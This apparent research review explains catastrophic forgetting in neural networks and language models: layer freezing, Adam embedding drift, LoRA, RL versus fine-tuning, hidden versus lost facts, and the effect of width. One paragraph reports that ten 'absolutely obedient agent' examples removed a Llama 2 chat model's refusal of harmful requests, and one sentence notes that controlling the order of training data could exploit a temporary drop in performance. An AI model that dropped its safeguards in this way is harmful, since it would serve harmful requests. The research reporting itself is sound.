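|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | −23.3 | −0.6 | −15.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | −35.9 | −7.7 | −16.3 |
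| Qwen2.5-VL | −24.6 | +0.6 | −10.9 |

On this reading, freezing attention prevented 33%, 55% and 56% of the loss in the three models, at least as much as Han and colleagues found. In every model, the loss from training both kinds of layers together also exceeded the sum of the losses from training each kind alone, by 7 to 14 points. So training the attention layers can be safe on its own but still add to the loss when the feedforward layers are trained too.

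The two studies still differ in how much freezing the feedforward layers helped. It prevented nearly all of the loss in two of Zhu and colleagues' models and about 79% in the third, but never more than 48% in Han and colleagues' experiments. Han and colleagues used smaller models and let the embeddings train. With the feedforward layers frozen, the attention layers and embeddings had to do all the learning, and may have changed in more harmful ways than usual.

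Han and colleagues leave open whether attention contributes independently to the forgetting, because the frozen parts differ in size and several parts may be necessary for the same damage. The percentages can therefore add up to more than 100.

### Words that the new data never contains

Han and colleagues trained six models on 40 million tokens of Korean text, freezing different groups of weights according to how large their gradients usually were. In five of the models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing learning. Freezing attention and feedforward weights with equally small gradients prevented less than 3%. The sixth model, the smallest, broke down at its usual learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

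Most of these weights belong to tokens that are rare or absent in the new text. In one model, 85,143 of the roughly 152,000 tokens never occurred as a right answer in the Korean data. The gradient shows why their embeddings change anyway. If the right token is y, the loss is −log p_y, and its gradient with respect to the embedding of token t is

(p_t − 1) × h for the right token, and p_t × h for every other token.

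Each training step therefore moves the correct token's embedding towards the running sum h and all the others away from it. Tokens that occur in the new data move in both directions, while a token that never occurs is pushed away at every position in the text. The running sums for different positions share a component, so these pushes add up. In three of the Korean runs, a single direction accounted for 66% to 81% of the movement of absent tokens, measured by squared distance, but only 3% to 13% of the movement of common tokens.

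In plain gradient descent this would hardly matter, because the probability p_t of an English word in the middle of a Korean text is tiny. But most language models train with Adam, a method that rescales the step for each weight:

step = η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If a weight's gradient is always 10⁻⁷, then m and √v are both 10⁻⁷ and the step is 91% of η. If the gradient is always 0.01, which is 100,000 times larger, the step is only slightly larger, at almost exactly η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values largely cancel in m, and the weight moves less.

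Adam therefore gives examples with little gradient overlap less protection than the first-order rule predicts. A weight that contributes almost nothing to the overlap can still move at nearly full speed if its gradient always has the same sign. This problem doesn't affect input embeddings, because the embedding of an absent token has zero gradient. Freezing the low-gradient weights in these embeddings made no difference to forgetting.

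Han and colleagues propose raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only. A weight with a steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ then takes 0.05% of a full step instead of 83%, while a weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁴ still takes half a step. In seven models with up to 12 billion weights, this prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting on Korean text, usually without reducing learning. The results for Pythia-410M varied a lot between runs, and two of the six benefited little and learned less.

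The change has to take effect during training. When Han and colleagues removed the shared direction of movement from the absent tokens' embeddings after training, they reversed less than 5% of the forgetting at best. Removing the rest of the movement and keeping the shared direction made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. They conclude that the remaining changes compensated for the shared drift, so undoing one without the other does not restore the old model. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, but the results show that a change can be necessary for the damage even if reversing it later doesn't help.

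A model also tends to forget more when words from the old text are rare in the new text. Han and colleagues measured the share of positions in the old test texts where the correct token occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia-410M, this share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. The loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. A rise of 0.66 means that the typical probability of the correct token roughly halved. The ranking was the same in two other models, but the jump for Korean is partly due to a higher learning rate, which they estimate roughly quadrupled the forgetting. The share also does not predict well which of several models will forget most.

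The higher ε prevented 30% to 43% of the forgetting caused by training on the Korean instructions, but only 6% to 15% of that caused by the English ones, which contain few unfamiliar words. Most of the forgetting from the English data came from changes to the feedforward layers, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Training can make the old task's words less likely either by changing what the layers write into h or by changing the embeddings that h is compared with.

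### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how a weight matrix can change without choosing which layers matter. The correction that it adds to the old matrix W₀ is the product of two narrow matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 3,584 by 18,944 weights and r = 16, this reduces the number of trained weights from about 68 million to 360,000.

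In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training the feedforward layers with LoRA taught the model much less than ordinary training of those layers and caused about as much forgetting. After one training sequence, the model averaged 60.8% on the five skills with LoRA and 72.0% with ordinary training, while its benchmark averages were 72.2% and 72.8%. Evidently, training a small number of weights can still cause a general shift in the output.

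Han and colleagues found that much of LoRA's protection comes from freezing the output embeddings, which people usually do when they use LoRA but which is not part of the method itself. After training on Korean, a Qwen model's loss on old text rose by 0.12 with the output embeddings frozen and by 2.82, or 23 times as much, when they were trained too. Raising ε for those embeddings removed 91% of this increase.

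The low rank also helped. In TinyLlama, another small model, old-text loss rose by 0.06 with LoRA and frozen output embeddings. Ordinary training with the same embeddings frozen and the same learning rate raised it by 5.13 and did not teach the model Korean. But LoRA uses a learning rate about ten times higher than normal, so ordinary training would not usually use that rate.

### Putting old weights back

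Output shifts can be temporary, but a feedforward layer can also lose what it has stored. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers with a single attention layer and a feedforward part on random strings of 100 zeros and ones. Because these strings have no structure to generalize from, a model can continue one correctly only by remembering it. After 40,000 steps on one set of strings and another 40,000 on a new set, the models had forgotten the first set.

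Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the final model's feedforward weights with those saved just before the switch and kept the new attention weights. Without further training, this combination recalled the first set better than chance. The old feedforward weights must therefore have stored at least part of the forgotten strings, and the new attention layer still gave those weights usable input. Attention may also have stored some of the strings, since recall only had to be above chance.

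Attention seemed to learn something more general. When the model read one of 1,000 unfamiliar strings, a simple classifier could identify the string more than 80% of the time from the attention output, but well under 50% of the time from the feedforward output. Each attention head, one of several parallel sets of attention weights in the layer, tended to read from the same positions in every string. After the switch, the models also memorized new strings faster than they had at the start, and the largest one learned some of them from a single presentation. Training on the first set had therefore taught the models a useful way of reading strings, which they kept after forgetting the strings themselves.

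This division of labour supports Zhu and colleagues' advice to train attention when preserving old knowledge matters. It may also explain why their model learned less about medicine from attention training, since the medical answers depend on specific facts. But random strings exaggerate the need for storage, and the division may differ in large models, which have many attention layers.

### Reinforcement learning and smaller output shifts

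The models so far learned from answers that someone else supplied, a method called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on mathematics, science questions and software tool use with a language model of 3 billion weights, and on a simulated robot task with a larger model. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare the methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them more and more as the model improved at the new task.

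Of the measures Shenfeld and colleagues tested, the KL divergence between the original and the trained model's outputs on the new task best predicted forgetting under both methods. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%, and changes in hidden activity at most 55%.

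That experiment used a small feedforward network that had learned both to classify clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the task had many equally good solutions. Suppose the network sees a 4 and assigns a probability of 60% to "4", 19% to "8", 1% to "0" and 20% to odd digits. The smallest change that makes every answer correct is to drop the odd digits and scale up the rest, which gives 75% to "4", about 24% to "8" and about 1% to "0". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward reaches the solution that requires the smallest change. Supervised fine-tuning might instead teach the network to answer "0" every time. The version of the KL divergence used in their proof is 0.22 for the first change and 4.6 for the second.

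Supervised fine-tuning on ideal labels calculated for this task made the network forget even less than reinforcement learning did. So the advantage came from the answers the network learned to give, not from reinforcement learning itself. In the science task, training only on the language model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, which uses the wrong answers too. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

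Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear why a shift in outputs on the new task predicts damage to old ones. The first-order rule may partly explain it. If the gradient overlap between new and old examples is similar under both methods, the solution that changes outputs less on new examples should also change them less on old ones. Large weight changes need not matter, because many of them have little effect on any output.

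Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*) trained a model of 7 billion weights on a longer sequence of tasks, seven sets of questions about images. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 76.1% on the science questions and from 52.1% to 40.1% on the general benchmark MMMU. With reinforcement learning, the MMMU score rose to 54.2%, and the model did about as well on the seven tasks as one trained on all of them together. However, supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times higher, which may account for part of the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods at equal performance, which is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

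Lai and colleagues attribute the result to the examples that reinforcement learning skips. Their main method generates eight answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all eight earn the same reward, for example because they are all wrong, none differs from the average, so the question causes no reward-based update. Supervised fine-tuning would still push the model towards the right answer, even if the model gives it a very low probability. This fits the idea that smaller output shifts cause less forgetting, since a very unlikely answer requires a large shift. The experiment with ideal labels suggests that the size of the shift matters more than skipping examples, because the network trained on every example and still forgot little.

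However, *Taming the Implicit* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that forgetting under several reinforcement learning algorithms rises sharply when successive tasks are very different. Scaling each update according to how reliable the model's answers were and how sensitive its predictions were to change reduced final forgetting by 80% compared with one of these algorithms. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the two training methods on science questions and finds that the output shift alone does not fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the attention heads' original functions, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

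## New facts in a language model: old facts hidden and old facts lost

Zhu and colleagues' multimodal models regained abilities while learning something else, but the later training might have taught some of those abilities again. Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented facts, because they know exactly which ones a model has seen and can keep them out of later training.

### Spurious forgetting

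In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a language model on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions and answers about the same people. Finally, they trained it to answer such questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

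To find out whether the old facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on the questions about half of the old people, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored close to 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. The retraining could not have supplied these answers, since it covered different people. They call this kind of loss spurious forgetting and attribute it to a decline in "task alignment", the model's ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task.

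The test is good evidence that the facts survived. It is weaker evidence that the skill of answering questions did, because the retraining could have taught that skill again from the beginning.

In a second example, a Llama 2 chat model resisted every harmful request in a standard test, but resisted none after Zheng and colleagues trained it on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient agent. Training it on ten refusals of harmful requests then restored its resistance to about 99% of requests. This is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge, because ten examples might teach one general response like refusal afresh, but they cannot teach thousands of unrelated birthdays.

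Freezing the lowest layers during training on the new people raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and the model still learned the new answers almost perfectly. Replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. The benefit of freezing low layers is surprising, since in Ramasesh and colleagues' image classifiers the damage came mainly from layers near the output. But Zheng and colleagues found that changes in hidden activity started in the low layers and grew toward the output, so damage that is largest near the output can begin in lower layers.

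### Two groups of invented people

Zheng and colleagues' model needed old data to recover its old facts. But Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that a model could recover old facts while training only on new ones.

Palit and colleagues invented two groups of 2,000 people, A and B, with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers in half and used one half for A and the other for B, so nobody in A shared an employer, for example, with anybody in B. They trained a small transformer with eight attention layers and no feedforward layers on both groups together until it recalled every fact, then trained it on 500 new people. They counted a fact as recalled if the model correctly predicted the first token of the answer in a sentence whose wording it had not trained on.

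Recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily when the new people had answers from both halves. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of A fell to 12% within about 50 steps, while recall of B stayed mostly intact during the first phase of training. As training on the same new people continued, recall of A partly returned and then slowly declined again. Palit and colleagues call these three phases in the recall of A collapse, recovery and erosion.

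Even at the lowest point of the collapse, the model retained most of the information about A. For 86% of the facts, it scored the right answer above every other answer in A's half. Guessing would have done so for less than 2%, since each half contained more than 60 answers. The model was making errors because it scored answers in B's half above the right ones, not because it confused the people in A with one another.

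### How a common shift hides old facts

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a much smaller network that links keys to values. A key stands for a question about a person, and its value is the answer. Each key is a list of numbers with a shared part and an individual part:

k = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e

Every key shares the same unit vector μ, and each fact has its own random unit vector e. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of any two different keys is close to α. The main simulations used α = 0.5, 128 dimensions, 128 facts in each group and 32 possible answers.

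A first weight matrix W₁ turns a key k into a hidden state, h = W₁k. A normalization layer rescales this state to a fixed length, and a second matrix W₂, the readout, turns the result into a score for each answer. Transformers also contain normalization layers, and the models that Palit and colleagues trained have one just before the readout.

Let δ_b be the gradient of the loss on a new fact b with respect to its hidden state. A step of gradient descent on b changes W₁ by −η × δ_b × k_bᵀ, where η is the step size. The hidden state of an old fact a therefore changes by

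−η × (k_b · k_a) × δ_b

The inner product k_b · k_a is about α for every pair of facts. Averaging over all the new facts gives

change in h_a ≈ −η × α × (mean of δ_b)

As in the first-order rule, an overlap multiplies an error. But the right-hand side is the same for every old fact a, so all the old hidden states move the same distance in the same direction. The individual parts of the keys add small changes, which vary in sign and largely cancel as long as the new facts' errors have something in common.

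The new facts have something in common when all their answers lie in B's half. At first the model spreads its guesses for the new people over both halves, so almost every error includes a push towards B's half. The new facts have different answers within that half, so the pushes towards particular answers mostly cancel in the mean. If the new answers come from both halves, the pushes towards one half or the other cancel too.

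A shift of this kind can make an answer wrong without removing the information behind it. Suppose the right answer to a question about someone in A has a score of 6, the next-best answer in A's half has 3, and the best answer in B's half has 2. If the shift adds 5 to every score in B's half, the model picks the B answer, which now has 7, but the right answer still scores 3 more than any other in A's half. In the simulation, recall of A fell to 17%, but for 93% of A's facts the right answer still had the highest score in A's half. The readout weights for A's answers had changed by only about 5%.

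### Why normalization reverses the shift

Normalization shrinks the individual information in a hidden state when the common part shifts by a large amount. For example, a hidden state might have only two numbers, a common part and an individual part, and pass through a layer that scales every state to length 1. A shift of 3 in the common part turns the state (0, 1) into (3, 1), which the layer scales to about (0.95, 0.32). The individual part is still 1 in the hidden state, but only about a third of it reaches the readout.

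At the start of training on the new people, this shrinking lowers the loss. The model is confidently wrong about them, so the individual parts of their hidden states point to wrong answers. Gradient descent therefore makes the shift larger. Later, when the individual parts point to the right answers, the shift raises the loss, so gradient descent reduces it. The old keys share μ with the new ones, so the shift also gets smaller for A. The individual parts of A's hidden states have changed little, and the readout can use them again.

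Palit and colleagues derive an equation for s, the size of the shift, by assuming that it is the same for all new facts:

rate of change of s = α√d × σ × (σ × γ_shared − s × γ_individual) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions and σ is the size of the individual parts. The number γ_shared measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new questions over the model's current predictions, and γ_individual measures the same for the individual parts. At first γ_shared is positive and γ_individual is negative, so both terms make s grow. The shared direction can move predictions into B's half but cannot single out an answer within it, so γ_shared soon falls close to zero. Then s shrinks once γ_individual becomes positive. Without normalization the equation is just α × γ_shared, which has no term to reduce the shift.

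The reversal takes time because the network learns common features faster than individual answers. The mean error enters every hidden state with weight α, here 0.5, while a fact's own error enters its own state with weight 1/128.

Recall of A never fully recovers, partly because the force that reduces the shift weakens as errors on the new facts disappear. The readout also becomes biased towards B's half, and normalization does not reverse this. When the readout was frozen, recall of A recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

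Erosion comes from the small changes that remain after the mean change is subtracted. Each old hidden state drifts towards the answers of the new facts whose keys are most similar to its own. These drifts go in different directions for different facts, and training does not correct them. Erosion also damages the facts in B, although the common shift has little effect on them.

Removing the ingredients from the small network had different effects on recall of A.

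| Version of the small network | Recall of A |
|---|---|
| All ingredients present | collapses, partly recovers, then erodes |
| Keys with little in common (low α) | declines gradually |
| New answers from both halves | declines gradually |
| No normalization | collapses and does not recover |
| A simple nonlinearity (ReLU) in place of normalization | collapses and does not recover |

When the new answers came from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together almost as far, but the shift pushed the scores towards the new answers only a tenth as strongly. How far representations move is therefore a poor guide to forgetting unless one also knows how the movement affects the readout's output.

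Preventing the collapse did not preserve more facts in the long run. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared part of W₁'s change at every training step, recall of A no longer collapsed. But after 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% in the unmodified network, because the individual drifts continued.

### Taking the shift out of trained transformers

To test the explanation in the small transformer, Palit and colleagues compared each answer's scores before and during training on the new people. They averaged the changes over all facts in A about the same attribute and subtracted this average. The average contains nothing specific to any one person, so subtracting it cannot supply a missing fact. After this correction, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

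Applying only the average change produced a collapse and a recovery, but the collapse was shallower than the real one. Neither this common shift nor the drifts of individual facts cause the whole collapse alone. The shift brings many old facts close to the point of error, and the drifts then push them over it.

A second transformer, which had feedforward layers, showed the same pattern with a milder collapse. Its recall of A fell to 53% at step 30, rose to 93% and later declined to 75%. At step 30, subtracting the average change raised recall to 99%.

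They also restored groups of weights to their old values to see which ones produced the shift. In the attention-only model, the value and output matrices accounted for 84% of the shift, and the query and key matrices for 11%. In the model with feedforward layers, those layers accounted for about half, and the value and output matrices for about the other half. The shift therefore came far more from the weights that write information into the running sum than from those that select where to read. This fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, who reduced forgetting by freezing the matrices that each kind of layer uses to write its output.

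The timing of the recovery depended on how well the model had learned the new facts. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the lowest point came between step 34 and step 100, but the model always recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that moment. This range was not universal, though, since with 125 new people instead of 500, the model recalled 89% of their facts before A began to return. Higher learning rates also made the collapse deeper, which the equation for s does not cover.

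### The collapse in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues had built the conditions for a collapse into these transformers' training data. They next tried OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The old facts were 422 statements about real people, companies and places, and the model recalled 87% of them. They then trained it on one of two kinds of new facts. One kind assigned real employers, cities, countries and languages to invented people at random. The other paired real products with their real manufacturers, which the model did not yet know. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

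In the minimal model, the change to W₁ that the new facts have in common lies along one input direction and one output direction. The change in any weight matrix can be split into a sum of patterns of this kind, ordered by size. Palit and colleagues subtracted the largest pattern from the change in each of the 112 matrices in the model's attention and feedforward layers. This pattern made up about 15% of a typical change, measured by squared size. The table shows recall before and after the subtraction, with 250 invented people in the first case.

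| New facts | Training step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, pattern removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Subtracting a random pattern of the same size had no effect on the old facts, so the result is not a general benefit of small edits to the weights.

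When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed while the model still knew almost none of the new ones. Recall then recovered modestly before gradually declining again. After 400 steps, it was still less than half its original level. With 1,000 invented people, the collapse was deeper and lasted longer.

With real products, recall never recovered. But removing the largest pattern at step 400 restored 24 of the 32 percentage points lost, so about three quarters of the knowledge that seemed lost was only hidden. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the information in the names. The model can guess from a car's name that its manufacturer is a carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping it choose among the new answers, and training does not undo the shift. An invented person's name gives no such help. If this is right, the same shared structure makes new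 facts easier to learn and stops the model from recalling old ones. But the two kinds of facts also differ in other ways, and the comparison involves only one pretrained model.

The edit also removes part of what the model has just learned, as the last column shows, which limits its value as a remedy. But it does not simply return the model to an earlier stage of training. The edited model recalled 34% of the new product facts and 88% of the old facts. During ordinary training, the model recalled only 73% of the old facts when it reached the same level on the new ones.

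Palit and colleagues suggest that a shift towards new answers may be one form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues described. There may be other forms. Zheng and colleagues took their old and new people from a single dataset, apparently without keeping the two groups' answers separate. In the small network, overlapping answers like these produced gradual forgetting instead of a collapse.

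### The stability gap

Performance on an old task can also drop temporarily while the network is still practising it. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) identified this effect in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* and called it the stability gap. A network trained with replay may do badly on the old task just after the new one begins but perform both well by the end of training, so researchers who test only at the end will miss the drop.

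Researchers at the University of Groningen and KU Leuven discuss the effect in a 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Groningen's news article on their work, *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), distinguishes lasting forgetting, which happens when practice on the old task stops, from temporary forgetting, which happens even while practice continues.

In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the model never saw the old facts again, so it must have recovered them from information still in its weights. Recovery from a stability gap is harder to interpret, because the network may be relearning the old task from the replayed examples. The two effects may still share a cause. When Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of A's 128 facts to their minimal network, the lowest recall of the other 112 rose from 17% to 50%. The replay counteracted a shift that affected all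 of A. Whether such a shift causes the stability gap in larger networks is an open question.

Van de Ven (2026) points out in *Forgetting in Brains and Machines* that the gap occurs even with full replay, when the network trains on all the old data together with the new. A straight line through weight space leads from the solution for the old task to a solution for both, without any forgetting along the way, but gradient descent takes a different route, as it did in the two-weight model. The temporary drop could matter in a system that has to keep working safely while it learns, and someone who controlled the order of its training data might exploit it.

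The Groningen and Leuven researchers ask whether people also have a stability gap. In the experiment van de Ven outlines, people first practise one task until they do it well, then practise it together with a second. If they have a stability gap, their performance on the first task should fall soon after the second begins and then recover.

### Testing whether knowledge is hidden or erased

Showing that a model has kept a fact is easier than showing that it has lost one. Passing a test shows that the information survived in some form, but a model can also fail a test for a fact it still stores.

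The simplest way to test whether old facts are hidden or lost is to keep training the model on the new data. If the old facts return, they were hidden, because the new data doesn't contain them. If they don't return, they may still be hidden, since facts can stay hidden indefinitely, as they did when OLMo learned about real products.

Zheng and colleagues showed that briefly retraining a model on some old examples can bring back others. In a test for hidden facts, the retrained examples must not reveal the answers to the tested ones, or the model may learn those answers instead of recovering them. This makes the test more specific than the older savings measure, which tracks how quickly a network relearns the same items. Too little retraining could make hidden facts look lost. In the minimal network, replaying a single old fact barely helped the rest, because the network soon answered that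 fact correctly through its individual part and stopped correcting the common shift.

Changing the prompt can show that an ability is hidden rather than lost, and it requires no training. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), cited by Palit and colleagues, used this method to restore abilities that seemed lost in language models. If a new prompt works without containing hints or examples, the ability was still in the weights, but a failure is inconclusive because another prompt might have worked. Ordinary rewording did not prevent the collapse in Palit and colleagues' transformers, which were always tested with wordings absent from training. Linear probes don't require finding the right prompt, but they can detect information that the rest of the model can't use.

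Testing whether a model ranks the right answer above plausible alternatives can reveal knowledge that ordinary accuracy misses. Before its new training, OLMo got 54 of the 422 old questions wrong. In 47 of these cases, it already ranked the right answer first among the possible answers, and was wrong only because it ranked a continuation that was not an answer even higher. Early in the new training, recall of the old facts rose to about 93%, and every newly correct answer came from those 47 cases. However, the test supplies a list of candidates, and if the list is short, a faint trace of the fact or a lucky guess may be enough to put the right answer first.

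Subtracting a common shift from the model's scores can show both whether the old facts survived and what hid them. The subtraction gives a small hint by restoring the model's earlier bias toward A's half of the answers, but that cannot explain how the model picks the right answer among dozens. Editing the weights is a less sensitive test. When recall was lowest in the attention-only transformer, removing the largest pattern from each weight change raised it from 12% to only 57%, while subtracting the shift from the scores restored nearly all of it. The weight edit alone would have made many surviving facts look lost. Both methods require a record of the model from before the new training.

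No test of this kind can prove that a fact has been erased, because a better test might still recover it. Errors can be more direct evidence of overwriting. When the minimal network got a fact in A wrong, it gave the answer from the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as the answer from a randomly chosen new fact.

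## Frequent and rare tasks trained together

McCloskey and Cohen's network learned all its addition facts when they were mixed from the start. But a network trained on a mix still learns one batch at a time, and most batches don't include a rare task. Between the batches that do, the network trains only on other tasks, which may change the weights the rare task needs. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found that wide networks can retain a rare task through these gaps, while narrow ones often cannot.

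They started from scaling laws, which predict a language model's loss from its number of weights N and its amount of training data D:

loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

More data shrinks the last term but not the middle one, so a small model, however long it trains, should miss something that a larger model learns. Huang and colleagues asked what the small model misses.

### Which features a network keeps

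To get an exact answer, they trained linear networks on a mix of 32 tasks. The tasks share an encoder, a layer that compresses 1,024 input numbers into fewer hidden units. The number of hidden units is the network's width. Each task has its own output weights, and every example is labeled with its task.

A feature is a direction in the input that a task's answers depend on. Its strength is the loss on that task when the encoder leaves the feature out. Huang and colleagues define a feature's utility as its strength times the frequency of its task, and prove that the best encoder of width N keeps the N features with the highest utilities. The remaining loss is the sum of the utilities of the features left out.

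Suppose the common tasks have four features with utilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02, and a rare task has one feature with utility 0.05.

| Width | Common features kept | Rare feature (0.05) | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | lost | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | kept | 0.02 |
| 5 | all four | kept | 0 |

To see why, take a network that has learned only common features and turn the direction it uses for the weakest one by an angle θ towards the rare feature. The total loss changes by

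(utility of the weakest common feature kept − utility of the rare feature) × sin²θ

At width 3, the weakest common feature kept has utility 0.1. A turn of 45° raises the loss by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so gradient descent turns the direction back. At width 4, the weakest common feature kept has utility 0.02, and the same turn lowers the loss by 0.015. Gradient descent then continues until the rare feature has replaced the common one, which raises the loss on the common tasks by 0.02. The network has room for all the features only at width 5.

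The trained networks followed the rule closely. When each task had a single feature, a network of width N learned the N most frequent tasks and missed the others, although it could have learned any of them alone. In the main experiment, training narrow networks ten times as long did not help them learn the tasks they had missed. Frequency alone did not determine what the networks learned, because some tasks depended on more strong features than others. In one version, networks learned the third feature of the rarest task before some weaker features of more frequent tasks.

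The rule also suggests that training on a rare task more often can preserve it without enlarging the network. If the rare task in the example came up more than twice as often, its utility would exceed 0.1 and the network would retain it at width 3.

### Losing a task before it returns

The smallest case has one hidden unit and two tasks with one feature each. Let θ be the angle between the unit's direction and the common task's feature. An angle of 90° would suit the rare task perfectly. When θ is small, each step on the common task multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size, so G steps multiply it by about (1 − 2η)^G. With η = 0.01, 82% of the angle is left after 10 steps and 13% after 100. A step on the rare task enlarges the angle in about the same proportion, so the unit ends up aligned with the more frequent task's feature. With two units, each can specialise in one task.

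To test this in the larger mix, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps and then put many examples of it into one batch, so its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each of these batches but forgot it before the next, while wide networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it the next time. Performance on the frequent tasks hardly dropped at any width.

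Wide networks retain more because the common tasks stop producing large updates. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient of the common tasks is at most

2 × √(highest common utility × remaining loss on the common tasks)

In the example, a network that has learned only the two strongest common features has 0.12 of the common features' loss left, and the limit is 0.49. The limit falls to 0.2 when the network has learned three features and to zero when it has learned all four, because of the error factor in the first-order rule.

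### New tasks in a language model's training text

Huang and colleagues then trained language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion weights, using the design of the openly documented OLMo models. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of tasks that no ordinary text would contain. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, each example is two of these tokens followed by a third token that shows whether the first has the smaller number. In "address analyze pony", "pony" means that "address" has the smaller number. A second task was to add the two numbers and drop the hundreds. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so a model could do well on them only by learning how the tokens were ordered.

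The frequency of the examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and this was also true on the unseen pairs. At 10 to 100 comparisons per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task when they had the same loss on ordinary text, so size only made learning faster. At one comparison per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, while the larger ones kept learning.

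Models also learned the comparison task less well when 100 examples came together every 100 batches than when one came in each batch. They may have forgotten the task during the gaps, but bunching also replaces a hundred small steps on the task with a single step, and the Adam optimizer limits how large that step can be. Comparing wide and narrow networks at the same gap avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence about retention.

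Huang and colleagues looked for interference directly by measuring gradients in the first feedforward layer, on the hidden units that mattered most to the comparison task. They calculated the cosine between the gradients from ordinary text and from all 10,000 comparisons. In the model with 1 billion weights, the cosine averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. In the model with 20 million weights, it averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, and varied widely from batch to batch.

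Huang and colleagues treat any value away from zero as interference. But under the first-order rule, a positive value should help the task, so the average of 0.10 does not by itself indicate damage. The swings are more informative because they show that ordinary text kept moving the small model along the direction the task depended on. Random directions also overlap more in a smaller space, which may explain part of the difference.

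### Width when tasks come one after another

When a network trains on a mix of tasks, examples of a rare task eventually recur, and the common tasks have usually left some capacity for it. In sequential training, the old task's examples do not recur, and the new task starts with large errors. The evidence that larger networks help is much less consistent for sequential training.

In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues trained small feedforward networks on handwritten digits rotated to five angles, one angle at a time. Widening the layers from 32 to 2,048 units reduced average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points, while adding layers did not help. The gradients of different tasks were also closer to perpendicular in wider networks. But Ramasesh and colleagues had found that width made little difference in their image classifiers.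 *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the benefit did not persist when networks were trained to high accuracy, and *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that each further increase in width helped less.

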